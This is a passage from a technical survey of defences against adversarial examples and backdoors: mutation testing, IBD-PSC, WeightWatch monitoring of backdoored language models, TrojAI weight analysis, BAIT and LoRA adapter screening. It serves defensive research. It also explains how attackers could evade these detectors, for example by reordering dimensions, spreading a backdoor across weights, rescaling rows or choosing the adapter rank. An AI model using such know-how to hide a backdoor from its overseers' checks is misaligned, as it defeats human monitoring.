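Software engineers use mutation testing to check how good a set of tests is. They put small errors into a program and count how many the tests catch. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), Wang, Dong and colleagues use this idea to detect adversarial inputs. They make many slightly altered copies of a classifier, called mutants, and count how many give an image a new label. Their earlier detector, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), altered the image instead of the model.

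There are four ways of making a mutant, and each alters a small random share of the network:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces individual weights with random values, drawn from a normal curve with the mean and spread of that layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights within each chosen neuron.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of chosen neurons in the same layer.
- Neuron activation inversion multiplies a chosen neuron's weights by −1.

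The defender discards any mutant whose test accuracy is below 90% of the original's. The statistic is the label change rate:

ς(x) = (mutants that give x a different label) / (all mutants)

Wang and colleagues made 500 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, each by inverting 0.5% of the network's 7,914 neurons (about 40). Clean images that the original network classified correctly changed label on 5.1% of the mutants, compared with 34.0% for adversarial images made with CW and 47.7% for those made with DeepFool.

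This is probably because these attacks stop just past a decision boundary, and altering the weights shifts the boundary. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that attacks that can't use the model's gradients may stop farther away. Consistent with this, images made on a substitute network had the lowest rate of any attack on CIFAR-10, at 21.7%, but their rate on MNIST was about 54%, among the highest.

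#### An example with 100 mutants

Running a fixed number of mutants wastes time on obvious cases, so the detector uses a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Let h be the threshold for the label change rate and δ a small margin, with p₁ = h − δ and p₀ = h + δ. After n mutants, of which z changed the label, the detector computes

R = [p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ]

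R is how many times more likely the count is if the rate is just below the threshold than if it is just above it. With both error limits set to 5%, the detector accepts the image when R reaches 19 and flags it when R falls to 1/19.

In the most sensitive setting for CIFAR-10, h is 5.96%, the upper end of the confidence interval for the clean average, and δ is a tenth of h. Each changed label then multiplies R by 0.818, and each unchanged label by 1.013. The table applies these factors to images whose labels change at the average rates, with the changes spread evenly.

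| Image | Labels changed by 100 mutants | R after 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no changes | 0 | 3.6 | undecided |
| Clean, average | 5 | 1.2 | undecided |
| Made on a substitute network | 22 | 0.03 | flagged after about 86 |
| CW | 34 | 0.003 | flagged after about 50 |
| DeepFool | 48 | 0.0001 | flagged after about 33 |

After an image is tested on 100 mutants, 20 label changes are enough to flag it as adversarial, but even zero changes are not enough to accept it as clean. An image whose label never changes needs 233 mutants before it can be accepted.

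#### Results and cost

The next table gives averages over the attacks and the ordinary test images that the network misclassified, which Wang and colleagues also count as adversarial. The number of runs covers only these images.

| Operator | MNIST: detected | MNIST: false positives | MNIST: runs | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false positives | CIFAR-10: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 76 | 85.5% | 20.7% | 122 |
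| Activation inversion | 96.4% | 10.3% | 74 | 90.6% | 26.0% | 86 |
| Neuron switching | 83.9% | 5.3% | 145 | 56.6% | 15.4% | 303 |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 105 | 74.8% | 18.4% | 176 |

The operator that detects the most attacks on CIFAR-10 also flags a quarter of clean images. The 5% error limits don't prevent this, because they only cover mistakes in estimating an image's label change rate. A clean image with a true rate of 15% is above the threshold, so the test flags it even when the estimate is accurate. Raising the threshold to two or three times the average rate for clean images produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

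Altering the model worked better than altering the image against some attacks but not others. On CIFAR-10, activation inversion had an AUROC of 0.926 against CW, compared with 0.839 for the earlier detector, but only 0.896 against FGSM, compared with 0.910.

Making one accurate mutant for CIFAR-10 with activation inversion took 16 seconds, so making 100 would take about 27 minutes. But a defender can make them in advance and reuse them, and running each one then takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that checking an image takes less than a tenth of a second.

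All the attacks in these experiments were static. As with the noise test for images, an attacker could probably evade the detector by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. Keeping the mutants secret would offer limited protection, since an attacker with the weights can make similar mutants and test attacks against them.

### IBD-PSC: amplifying the network until clean images fail

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. When certain parameters of a backdoored network were enlarged, its confidence in its answers fell for clean images but stayed high for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at nearly the same rate for both kinds of image.

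The method changes the batch-normalisation layers, which many image classifiers use to keep activations in a steady range. Such a layer turns an activation a into

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. Amplifying the layer means multiplying γ and β by 1.5, which makes its output 1.5 times as large.

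The defender needs the model's weights and about 100 clean images:

1. Amplify the last batch-normalisation layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five altered copies of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Run a new image through the original network and note the predicted class.
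4. Average the probabilities that the five copies give to that class. This is the PSC score, and the defender flags the image if it is above 0.9.

Suppose the original network labels a clean image "cat", and the copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0. The score is 0.14, and the image passes. A triggered image with probabilities of 0.99, 1, 1, 0.99 and 1 scores 0.996.

An older detector, SCALE-UP, multiplies the pixel values instead. Black areas stay the same because their pixel values are 0. Unlike parameters, pixel values also can't go above 255, so white areas stay the same too, and a white trigger can disappear into a background that has turned white.

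Detection depends heavily on which layers are amplified. When Hou and colleagues amplified every batch-normalisation layer, the AUROC fell to 0.66 against Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, and to 0.22 against an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels correct. They start amplifying from the end of the network because earlier work found that complicated triggers show up mainly in later layers.

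#### Why triggered images stay confident

In their theoretical argument, Hou and colleagues model the features at one layer as normal distributions, one for each class. In a backdoored network, a small trigger has to move images from every other class into the target class, which the attacker chose. They show that, in this simplified model, the target class must then have the widest distribution, and therefore the highest density far from all the centres. Amplification pushes features outwards, so a clean image eventually moves into the target class, while a triggered image is already there.

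In a one-dimensional example, an ordinary class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A feature value of 2 is about three times as likely to belong to the ordinary class. Multiplying it by 1.5 three times moves it to 6.75, where the target class is over 100 times as likely.

According to the theorem, amplifying a single layer enough will always send clean images to the target class, but this doesn't always happen in real networks. With one backdoor built to evade detection, amplifying the first layer by a factor of 100,000 sent only 0.44% of clean images to the target class. The method therefore amplifies several layers by a modest factor.

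The argument also implies that genuine images of the target class should stay in that class when the weights are changed, and so look triggered. This was not a serious problem for most of the attacks, but it was for WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. BATT's trigger is a rotation of the image, ISSBA uses a different faint pattern for each image, and SRA replaces a small part of a trained network.

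| Attack | AUROC, SCALE-UP | AUROC, IBD-PSC | False positives, target class | False positives, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 0.644 | 0.998 | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 0.672 | 0.984 | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 0.942 | 1.000 | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 0.580 | 0.976 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The detector has a high AUROC of 0.984 for WaNet, but at the chosen threshold it rejects more than two thirds of the genuine images in one class. If all ten classes are equally common, it rejects about 14% of clean images overall. The SRA result is useful because in that attack the attacker edits the weights directly.

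Hou and colleagues tested 13 attacks, and the AUROC was at least 0.93 in the main tests on three image datasets. They report an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, but the seven figures in that row average 0.874, so their comparison is slightly unfair to SCALE-UP. On networks without a backdoor, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 2 to 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 6 to 7% of traffic-sign images.

Each image needs six runs instead of one, which is far fewer than mutation testing needs. The defender can do these runs in parallel with enough memory. But the method depends on batch normalisation, which most language models don't use.

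#### An attacker who trains against the detector

The attacker in this case controls the training, so an adaptive attack changes the model. Hou and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for classifying clean images correctly after amplification. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of the 12 tests and fell to 0.819 in the other, which used WaNet. They attribute this resistance to the fact that the defender chooses the layers after the attacker has finished, so the amplified layers usually differ from those used in training.

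The WaNet result used a weight of only 0.01 on the extra term. With a weight of 0.8, the AUROC was 0.947. An attack that becomes less effective when it puts more weight on evading the detector is probably badly tuned. Training against many choices of layers at once would be a more demanding test.

### Unstable adversarial examples, stable triggers

When the weights change, a network's output is less stable on an adversarial example than on a clean image, and more stable on a triggered input. A single threshold can therefore separate only one of the two from clean images. A defender who flags inputs with high label change rates will accept triggered inputs, and one who flags inputs with steady confidence will accept adversarial examples close to a decision boundary.

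Adding a second threshold to the same score isn't an easy solution, because the two detectors need weight changes of very different sizes. Mutation testing makes small changes, so clean images nearly always keep their labels. In one CIFAR-10 test of neuron switching, clean images changed label on just 0.02% of the mutants, so a triggered input couldn't be noticeably more stable. IBD-PSC changes the weights until the network misclassifies most clean images, so an adversarial example whose label also changes looks normal.

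A two-sided test would therefore need either a change of intermediate size, so that adversarial images could fall on either side of the clean ones, or two separate sets of altered networks. Wang and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both use one-sided rules. Their detectors could be run together, but the false alarms would add up. On CIFAR-10, activation inversion alone rejects 26% of clean images.

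Combining tests that use gentle and strong weight changes would still miss some attacks. In a network with no backdoor, an adversarial example far inside the wrong class's region may keep its label under gentle changes and be classified with less confidence under strong ones, just as a clean image is.

### Monitoring language models by weight difference

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If someone planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the difference between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights must contain it. In the small logistic model, the weights were (4, −3, 0) before the attack and (4, −3, 10) after it. The difference is (0, 0, 10), which is nonzero only for the trigger.

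Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to monitor a model's inputs. For a layer with base weights W_base and fine-tuned weights W_post, fine-tuning changes the response to an activation vector a by ΔW·a, where ΔW = W_post − W_base. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to activations along one direction, vᵢ, and adds output along another, uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. Suppose ΔW has a single part with σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0). An activation of (0.6, 0.8) produces an extra output of (5, 0), while (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, produces no extra output. If a trigger produces activations along v, the network's activity will shift sharply along u.

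The detector, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. Compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the network's main stream of activations.
2. Keep the 20 output directions with the largest σ from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary traffic through the model, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any of its word pieces falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

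This rule is two-sided, but it measures how activations align with the weight change, not how stable the answer is. The fine-tuned model's weights stay unchanged, so monitoring needs no extra runs.

One of the test models refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. A single direction from its fifth layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in the activations themselves, also separated them when given 313 triggered prompts. It failed with ten, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would normally have no triggered prompts.

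#### Detection on simulated traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan simulated ordinary use with 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, and one third from UltraChat. They used 90% of the conversations to set the ranges and the rest to measure false positives. In the first results, for 13 backdoored models, the method detected 44% to 100% of triggered uses, depending on the model, and all of them on nine models, with about 1% false positives.

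The current version of the paper covers 19 models. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small addition to the weights, and poisoning human feedback corrupts the ratings from which a model learns which answers people prefer.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Models | Triggered uses flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 5 | 100% on four, 66.7% on one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 9 | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
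| Poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The improvement came largely from better test models. The first set of fully fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, and the detector flagged only 56% and 73% of triggered uses on two of the three trigger types. Zhong and Raghunathan then retrained the models on cleaner data. The detector's success therefore depends partly on how the attacker trains the backdoor.

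They attribute the 66.7% to trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary traffic, so the recorded ranges already included the effect of these words. But when they repeated the attack with invented words, the figure rose only to 69.7%, so common words explain little of the gap.

On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT, a detector that doesn't need the weights, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each model.

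#### When the ranges or the base weights fail

The published algorithm widens a range whenever an input falls outside it, even if that input was an attack. The next prompt with the same trigger may then pass. The detection rates apply to the first use of a trigger, so a defender who wants to stop later uses has to avoid widening the ranges for flagged inputs until someone has examined them. Triggered prompts in the traffic used to set the ranges would cause the same problem.

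The method also needs the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone and got perfect detection on some models but nearly random results on others. A backdoor that was already in the base model appears in both sets of weights, so it largely cancels out of the difference.

They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it. One way is to reorder the network's internal dimensions, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes subtracting the base weights meaningless. The difference would then be unusually large, so a defender could detect the reordering by measuring the size of the difference. An attacker might instead try to spread the backdoor across many small parts of ΔW, outside the 20 that the detector checks.

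## Inspecting the weights without any input

Weight analysis is a way to judge the model itself before anyone has used it, whereas WeightWatch and the mutation tests use weights to judge an input. Weight analysis suits someone who downloads a finished model without its training data and doesn't know what a trigger might look like.

The largest test of the approach is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and started in 2020. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), in which "Trojan" means a backdoor.

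### The TrojAI task

In a typical round, research teams received a set of trained models and were told which ones had a backdoor. Each team wrote a program to estimate the probability that a model had one. The US standards institute, NIST, then ran the programs on new models, using machines without an internet connection. The teams had no access to these models, so detection had to be fully automatic.

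The organisers trained 19,264 models in 27 collections, and about half had backdoors. The smallest models had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included classifying images, finding objects in pictures, answering questions about a text, recognising malware, and steering an agent around lava in a simple game. One collection had 2,664 models, while the three collections of language models had 194 between them.

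Reese and colleagues report AUROC and cross-entropy for most detectors. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, rather than attacked inputs from clean ones. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also penalises unjustified confidence, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs a 50% probability of a backdoor scores 0.69, while one that outputs 1% for a backdoored model scores 4.6 on that model.

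### An outlying row in the last layer

Trojan Signatures, a 2021 method from a team at UC San Diego, examines only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In many networks, the previous step replaces negative values with zero, so the features that these weights multiply can't be negative. Increasing a row's weights therefore raises that class's logit for almost any image.

As Hou and colleagues argue for IBD-PSC, a trigger that works on every other class makes the network map a much wider range of features to the target class than to the others. Positive weights therefore build up in the target class's row of the weight matrix.

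To find such a row, the method adds up the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the whole range. Suppose five classes have row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4. Then

Q = (2.4 − 1.2) / (2.4 − 0.9) = 0.8

The usual cut-off for five values at the 5% level is 0.71, so the last class is an outlier and probably the attacker's target. The test takes almost no computation and needs no other models for comparison. But row sums vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so a defender who has a collection of clean and backdoored models can use those models to set a better threshold.

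A trigger that works on only one class of image doesn't need such a wide target class, so it may not produce an outlier. An attacker could also hide an outlier without changing any of the model's answers. Doubling a feature's value in the previous layer and halving the weights that multiply it in the last layer gives the same logits but different row sums. The attacker could choose which features to rescale so that the target row's sum is close to the others.

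### Learning from many clean and backdoored models

A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which could require larger weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, using one architecture from a TrojAI image round. The average sizes of clean and backdoored models' weights overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. A random forest given the size of every layer's weights classified 64% of new models correctly, so the weights did contain information about the backdoor.

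Most weight analysis in TrojAI therefore relied on learning from examples. A team from the research institute ICSI computed simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, spread, extreme values and several matrix norms, and trained a standard classifier on them. In one round on PDF malware, checking all the test models took 613 seconds, or about five seconds each.

Huster and colleagues use the weights themselves as features. Their method needs labelled models with the same architecture as the one under test:

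1. Rescale each tensor, meaning each separate block of weights in the network, so that its values have a standard deviation of 1. If all the models were fine-tuned from the same public model, subtract that model's weights.
2. Train a logistic regression on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in data held back from training.
3. Within these tensors, measure how well each single weight separates the two groups, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is farthest from 0.5.
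4. Train a final logistic regression on those 1,000 weights.

The second step helps guard against chance correlations. Suppose there are 40 labelled models, half of them backdoored, and 20 million weights unrelated to the backdoor. More than 10,000 of those weights would still have an AUROC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance. A large tensor could fill the list with such weights and displace a small tensor that contains real evidence. Testing each tensor on models outside the training set removes many of these false positives, but with so few models some will remain.

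#### Sorting the weights

The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose one unit has weights (2, −1) and another has (0.5, 3). Swapping the units, along with the later weights that use their outputs, leaves the network's answers unchanged. But the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 0.5, 3) to (0.5, 3, 2, −1), so the first weight in one model doesn't correspond to the first in another. Sorting the weights gives (−1, 0.5, 2, 3) in both cases. This keeps all the values but loses which unit each weight belongs to.

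Sorting matters most when the models start from different random weights. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, used such models, with backdoors designed to be hard to detect. According to Reese and colleagues, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 1.00 with or without sorting.

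Models fine-tuned from the same public model tend to keep their units in the same order, so sorting throws away useful information. In one TrojAI image round, sorting lowered the AUROC for ResNet models from 1.00 to 0.80. Another table in the same report gives 0.99 with sorting for the whole round, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction

The other main approach in TrojAI was trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion. For an image classifier, the defender takes clean images of one class and searches for a small patch that makes the model assign them all to another class. If a very small patch works, it may be the attacker's trigger or something close to it. The defender needs no suspect input but has to run the model, usually on clean examples, and the search can take a long time.

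Running time was a serious problem for object detectors, which find and label several objects in each picture. In round 10 the organisers allowed ten minutes per model, but existing search methods took an average of 50 hours. A team led from Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by trying only the most likely pairs of classes and dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

The table gives the AUROC for both kinds of weight analysis and for the methods that Reese and colleagues list under trigger reconstruction. A dash means they report no figure for that method.

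| Round and type of model | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12, malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
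| 17, malware in Android apps | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18, malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19, language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did as well as trigger reconstruction in several rounds and better in round 11, usually with much less computation, but it did much worse in round 13. For the rounds with game-playing agents, the SRI team describes a method that measures how much small changes in what the agent sees would change its decisions, then gives the results to a trained classifier. This method doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so the comparison is less direct for those rounds.

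Some of the weight-analysis scores are less useful than their AUROC suggests. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than answering 50% every time. In round 18, the weight statistics had an even worse cross-entropy of 0.97. These detectors often ranked models in the right order but were sometimes very confident and wrong. A defender who has to decide about a single model needs a reliable probability or threshold, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

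Trigger reconstruction can raise false alarms for a different reason. A model with no backdoor may have learned a shortcut, such as linking cows with grass, and a small patch that exploits the shortcut can look like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call these weaknesses natural trojans. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method compares the features that a patch changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets of features are largely the same, it classifies the patch as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17 to 41%.

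#### The perfect score on language models

The AUROC of 1.00 in round 19 comes from only 12 test models. The backdoors were also simple, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and another fixed phrase as the response.

The Purdue team's method, BAIT, searches for the response instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each word piece in the vocabulary as the start of an answer, and checks whether the following words become almost certain whatever the prompt was. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence tends to finish that sentence once given its beginning. In a wider set of tests that included several model families, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98. But a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may never produce the same sentence twice, so BAIT might not detect it.

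Despite this result, Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved security problem, because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has other models to compare them with. They call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. They also warn that defenders who find a backdoor can't be sure of removing it completely.

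### When the training models don't match the target

The two object-detection rounds show how much a learned detector depends on the examples it was trained on. In round 10, which used two architectures and a single dataset, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.96. In round 13, which used three architectures and several datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.52, barely above chance. The AUROC of the Purdue team's trigger reconstruction fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

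The collapse may also be partly due to having less data, since round 10 had 72 training models per architecture on average and round 13 had about 40. In practice a defender would face both problems. Someone who downloads a model with an unusual architecture would have to guess what kinds of backdoor an attacker might use, then train dozens of clean and backdoored copies of the model.

The SRI team tried to build a detector that would work on new architectures. They summarised each layer's weights as a histogram and used a classifier that ignores the order of the layers. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on game-playing agents, but only 0.68 in round 11 and 0.67 on PDF malware, where other kinds of weight analysis reached 0.99. A version that learned from the raw weights raised the PDF result to 0.80, but it needed too much memory for larger models. Ten layers with a million weights each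 did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

Learned detectors can sometimes detect backdoors whose triggers were absent from their training data. On small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing, sorting let the linear classifier reach an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers, one a checkerboard and the other a watermark. This is an easy test, because the task, the architectures and probably the training recipe stayed the same.

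The ICSI team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger unchanged. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets many tiny changes add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. Larger models also produce more features, so the detector needs more examples to avoid learning chance patterns in its training set. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

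### Singular values of LoRA adapters

Many people customise a language model by training an adapter and leaving the original weights alone. A LoRA adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to a weight matrix, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 needs 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. People share these small adapter files online, and an attacker can put a backdoor in one.

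Adapters are convenient for weight analysis because they store the change from the base model, ΔW, separately. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examine the singular values of ΔW, which WeightWatch also uses to choose which directions to monitor. They expect a backdoor to put most of the change in one direction, because linking a trigger to a response is simpler than learning to follow instructions.

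Suppose one adapter has singular values of (8, 1, 1) and another has (4, 3, 3). Both sets add up to 10, so the first value holds 80% of the total in one adapter and 40% in the other. The entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how evenly the total is spread, with pₖ as each value's share:

- For (8, 1, 1), it is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.64 nats.
- For (4, 3, 3), it is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 = 1.09 nats.

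The entropy of three values is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, so the second adapter's change is spread almost evenly, and the first adapter would look more suspicious.

The detector combines five statistics: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy, the overall size of ΔW, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme. It compares each statistic with its usual value in clean adapters and weights the results using logistic regression. Kurtosis and the share of the largest singular value together account for about 80% of the weighting, and entropy for only 4%.

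#### What the 97% is based on

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The reported accuracy of 97% comes from a test on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. The detector flagged 48 of the backdoored adapters and one of the clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2%, though the paper gives it as under 2%. With only 50 clean adapters tested, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

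Even at 2%, screening 10,000 clean adapters from a public collection would produce about 200 false alarms.

A worked example in the paper also raises doubts about how the team calculated the statistics. The largest singular value of a backdoored adapter is given as 8.5, or 92% of the sum of its singular values, so that sum must be about 9.2. The example gives the adapter's Frobenius norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size, as 12.3, but this norm can't be larger than the sum of the singular values. The numbers may be only illustrative.

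All the test adapters had rank 16, and the detector examined only the layer with the strongest backdoor signal in preliminary experiments. At rank 32, the backdoor blended into the ordinary changes from fine-tuning. This is a practical weakness because the attacker chooses the rank. The attacker could also train the adapter to spread its singular values more evenly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try this, and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

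### Weights altered after deployment

The methods so far are for finding a backdoor in a model of unknown origin. The task is easier if the defender has a trusted copy, because any difference from that copy is a reason to investigate. The defender can check for differences by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file that almost certainly differ if even one weight does.

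Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, give three reasons why a hash may not be enough. If a third party fine-tunes a model and publishes the result, there is no earlier hash of that version to compare with. An attacker can also time the change to coincide with a genuine update. And the defender can't tell from a changed hash what the attacker did.

The concern here is Weight Surgery, a 2023 attack on face recognition. The networks it targets turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings point in similar directions. The attacker edits only the weights of the last layer. A merge attack makes the network confuse two people, which could let one of them travel on the other's passport. A shatter attack stops the network from matching different photographs of the same person.

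Suppose two people's embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.28, so the network can tell them apart. If the attacker edits the last layer to set the second number to zero, both embeddings become (0.8, 0) and their similarity is 1. Real embeddings have many more numbers, so removing one direction hardly affects anyone else.

#### Comparing two layers

The detector of Khan and colleagues relies on the earlier layers still being intact. It is not weight analysis in the strict sense, because it runs pairs of photographs through the model and looks at the activations:

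1. Take 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 of different people. Measure the distances between the two photographs in each pair, both at the last layer and at an earlier one, and fit normal curves to them.
2. For a new pair, use the curves to calculate how likely it is that the photographs show different people, once for each layer.
3. Flag the pair if the two answers differ by more than a threshold.

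For a merged pair, the earlier layer might give a 97% chance of different people and the last layer 4%, a difference of 0.93. The two answers are usually close for an ordinary pair. The defender can set up the detector on a model that has already been attacked, without a clean copy.

The researchers attacked 1,000 copies of a face-recognition network with merges and another 1,000 with shatters. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the detector caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.0001, it caught 92.5% of merged pairs. These rates are per pair of photographs, so an airport that checked 100,000 travellers a day would have about 100 false alarms at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower one.

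An attacker who also edited the earlier layers could defeat the comparison. Merging two people who look alike is also harder to detect, because the earlier layer may not separate them clearly even without an attack.

#### Inputs chosen to check the weights

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, from 2019, checks a model through its answers, which is useful when the owner can't read the weights directly, for example because the model runs on someone else's server. The owner chooses inputs whose answers would change as much as possible if the weights changed. The weight gradient measures this sensitivity, so it helps to find these inputs. The owner then records the answers while the model is known to be sound. If the same inputs later give different answers, someone has altered the model.

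The small logistic model shows why the choice of input matters. Its weights were (4, −3, 0) before the attack and (4, −3, 10) after it.

| Test input | Logit before | Logit after | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62, unchanged |
| (1, 0, 0.1) | 4 | 5 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

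The first input can't reveal the change, because its third value is zero. The probability for the second input barely changes, because the model was already almost certain. The last input is the best choice if the server returns only a label, because its prediction flips from class 0 to class 1.

The owner has to keep these inputs secret, or an attacker could adjust the weights until the model gave the recorded answers. The check also can't find a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner recorded the answers.

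### Why the weights don't reveal an adversarial example

Methods that use only the weights cannot detect an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so any analysis of the weights, including a check for tampering, gives the same result whether or not there is an attack.

A detector trained to tell backdoored networks from clean ones need not learn to recognize even a general vulnerability to adversarial examples. Ordinary training leaves both kinds of network vulnerable, so this weakness does little to distinguish them. In TrojAI, for example, the Purdue team could find patches that fooled object detectors without a backdoor more than half the time.

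The weights contain information about how vulnerable a model is. In the small logistic model, for example, they are enough to calculate how far FGSM can move the logit. A defender could use such a figure to choose between models but not to detect adversarial inputs, because it is the same for a genuine input and an attacked one.

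## Twelve backdoor attacks against seventeen defences

Attackers have tried to hide backdoors by making the trigger hard to see in the image and by training the network so that triggered images produce much the same activations as genuine ones. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such backdoors survive defences that change the weights. For most of the 12 published attacks they tried, pruning or retraining the network usually stopped the trigger from working, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

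### The design of the comparison

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, a common convolutional network. Xu and colleagues repeated some of them on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, and on ImageNet200, a set of full-size photographs in 200 classes. For ImageNet200 they used InceptionNeXt, a newer network.

The 12 attacks differ in how they are hidden. BadNets stamps a patch on the image and Blend mixes in a pattern, and neither is well hidden. Three others use triggers that are harder to see: WaNet warps the image slightly, Bpp reduces the number of colours, and IAD makes a different trigger for every image. AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger. LC and Narcissus leave the labels of the poisoned images correct, so a person checking the training set won't find mislabelled pictures. Adap-Blend, SSDT and DFST are designed to make the activations of triggered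 and genuine images hard to tell apart. DFBA edits the weights of a trained model directly.

The 17 defences do quite different jobs, and few of them faced every attack.

| What the defence does | Methods | Attacks it faced |
|---|---|---|
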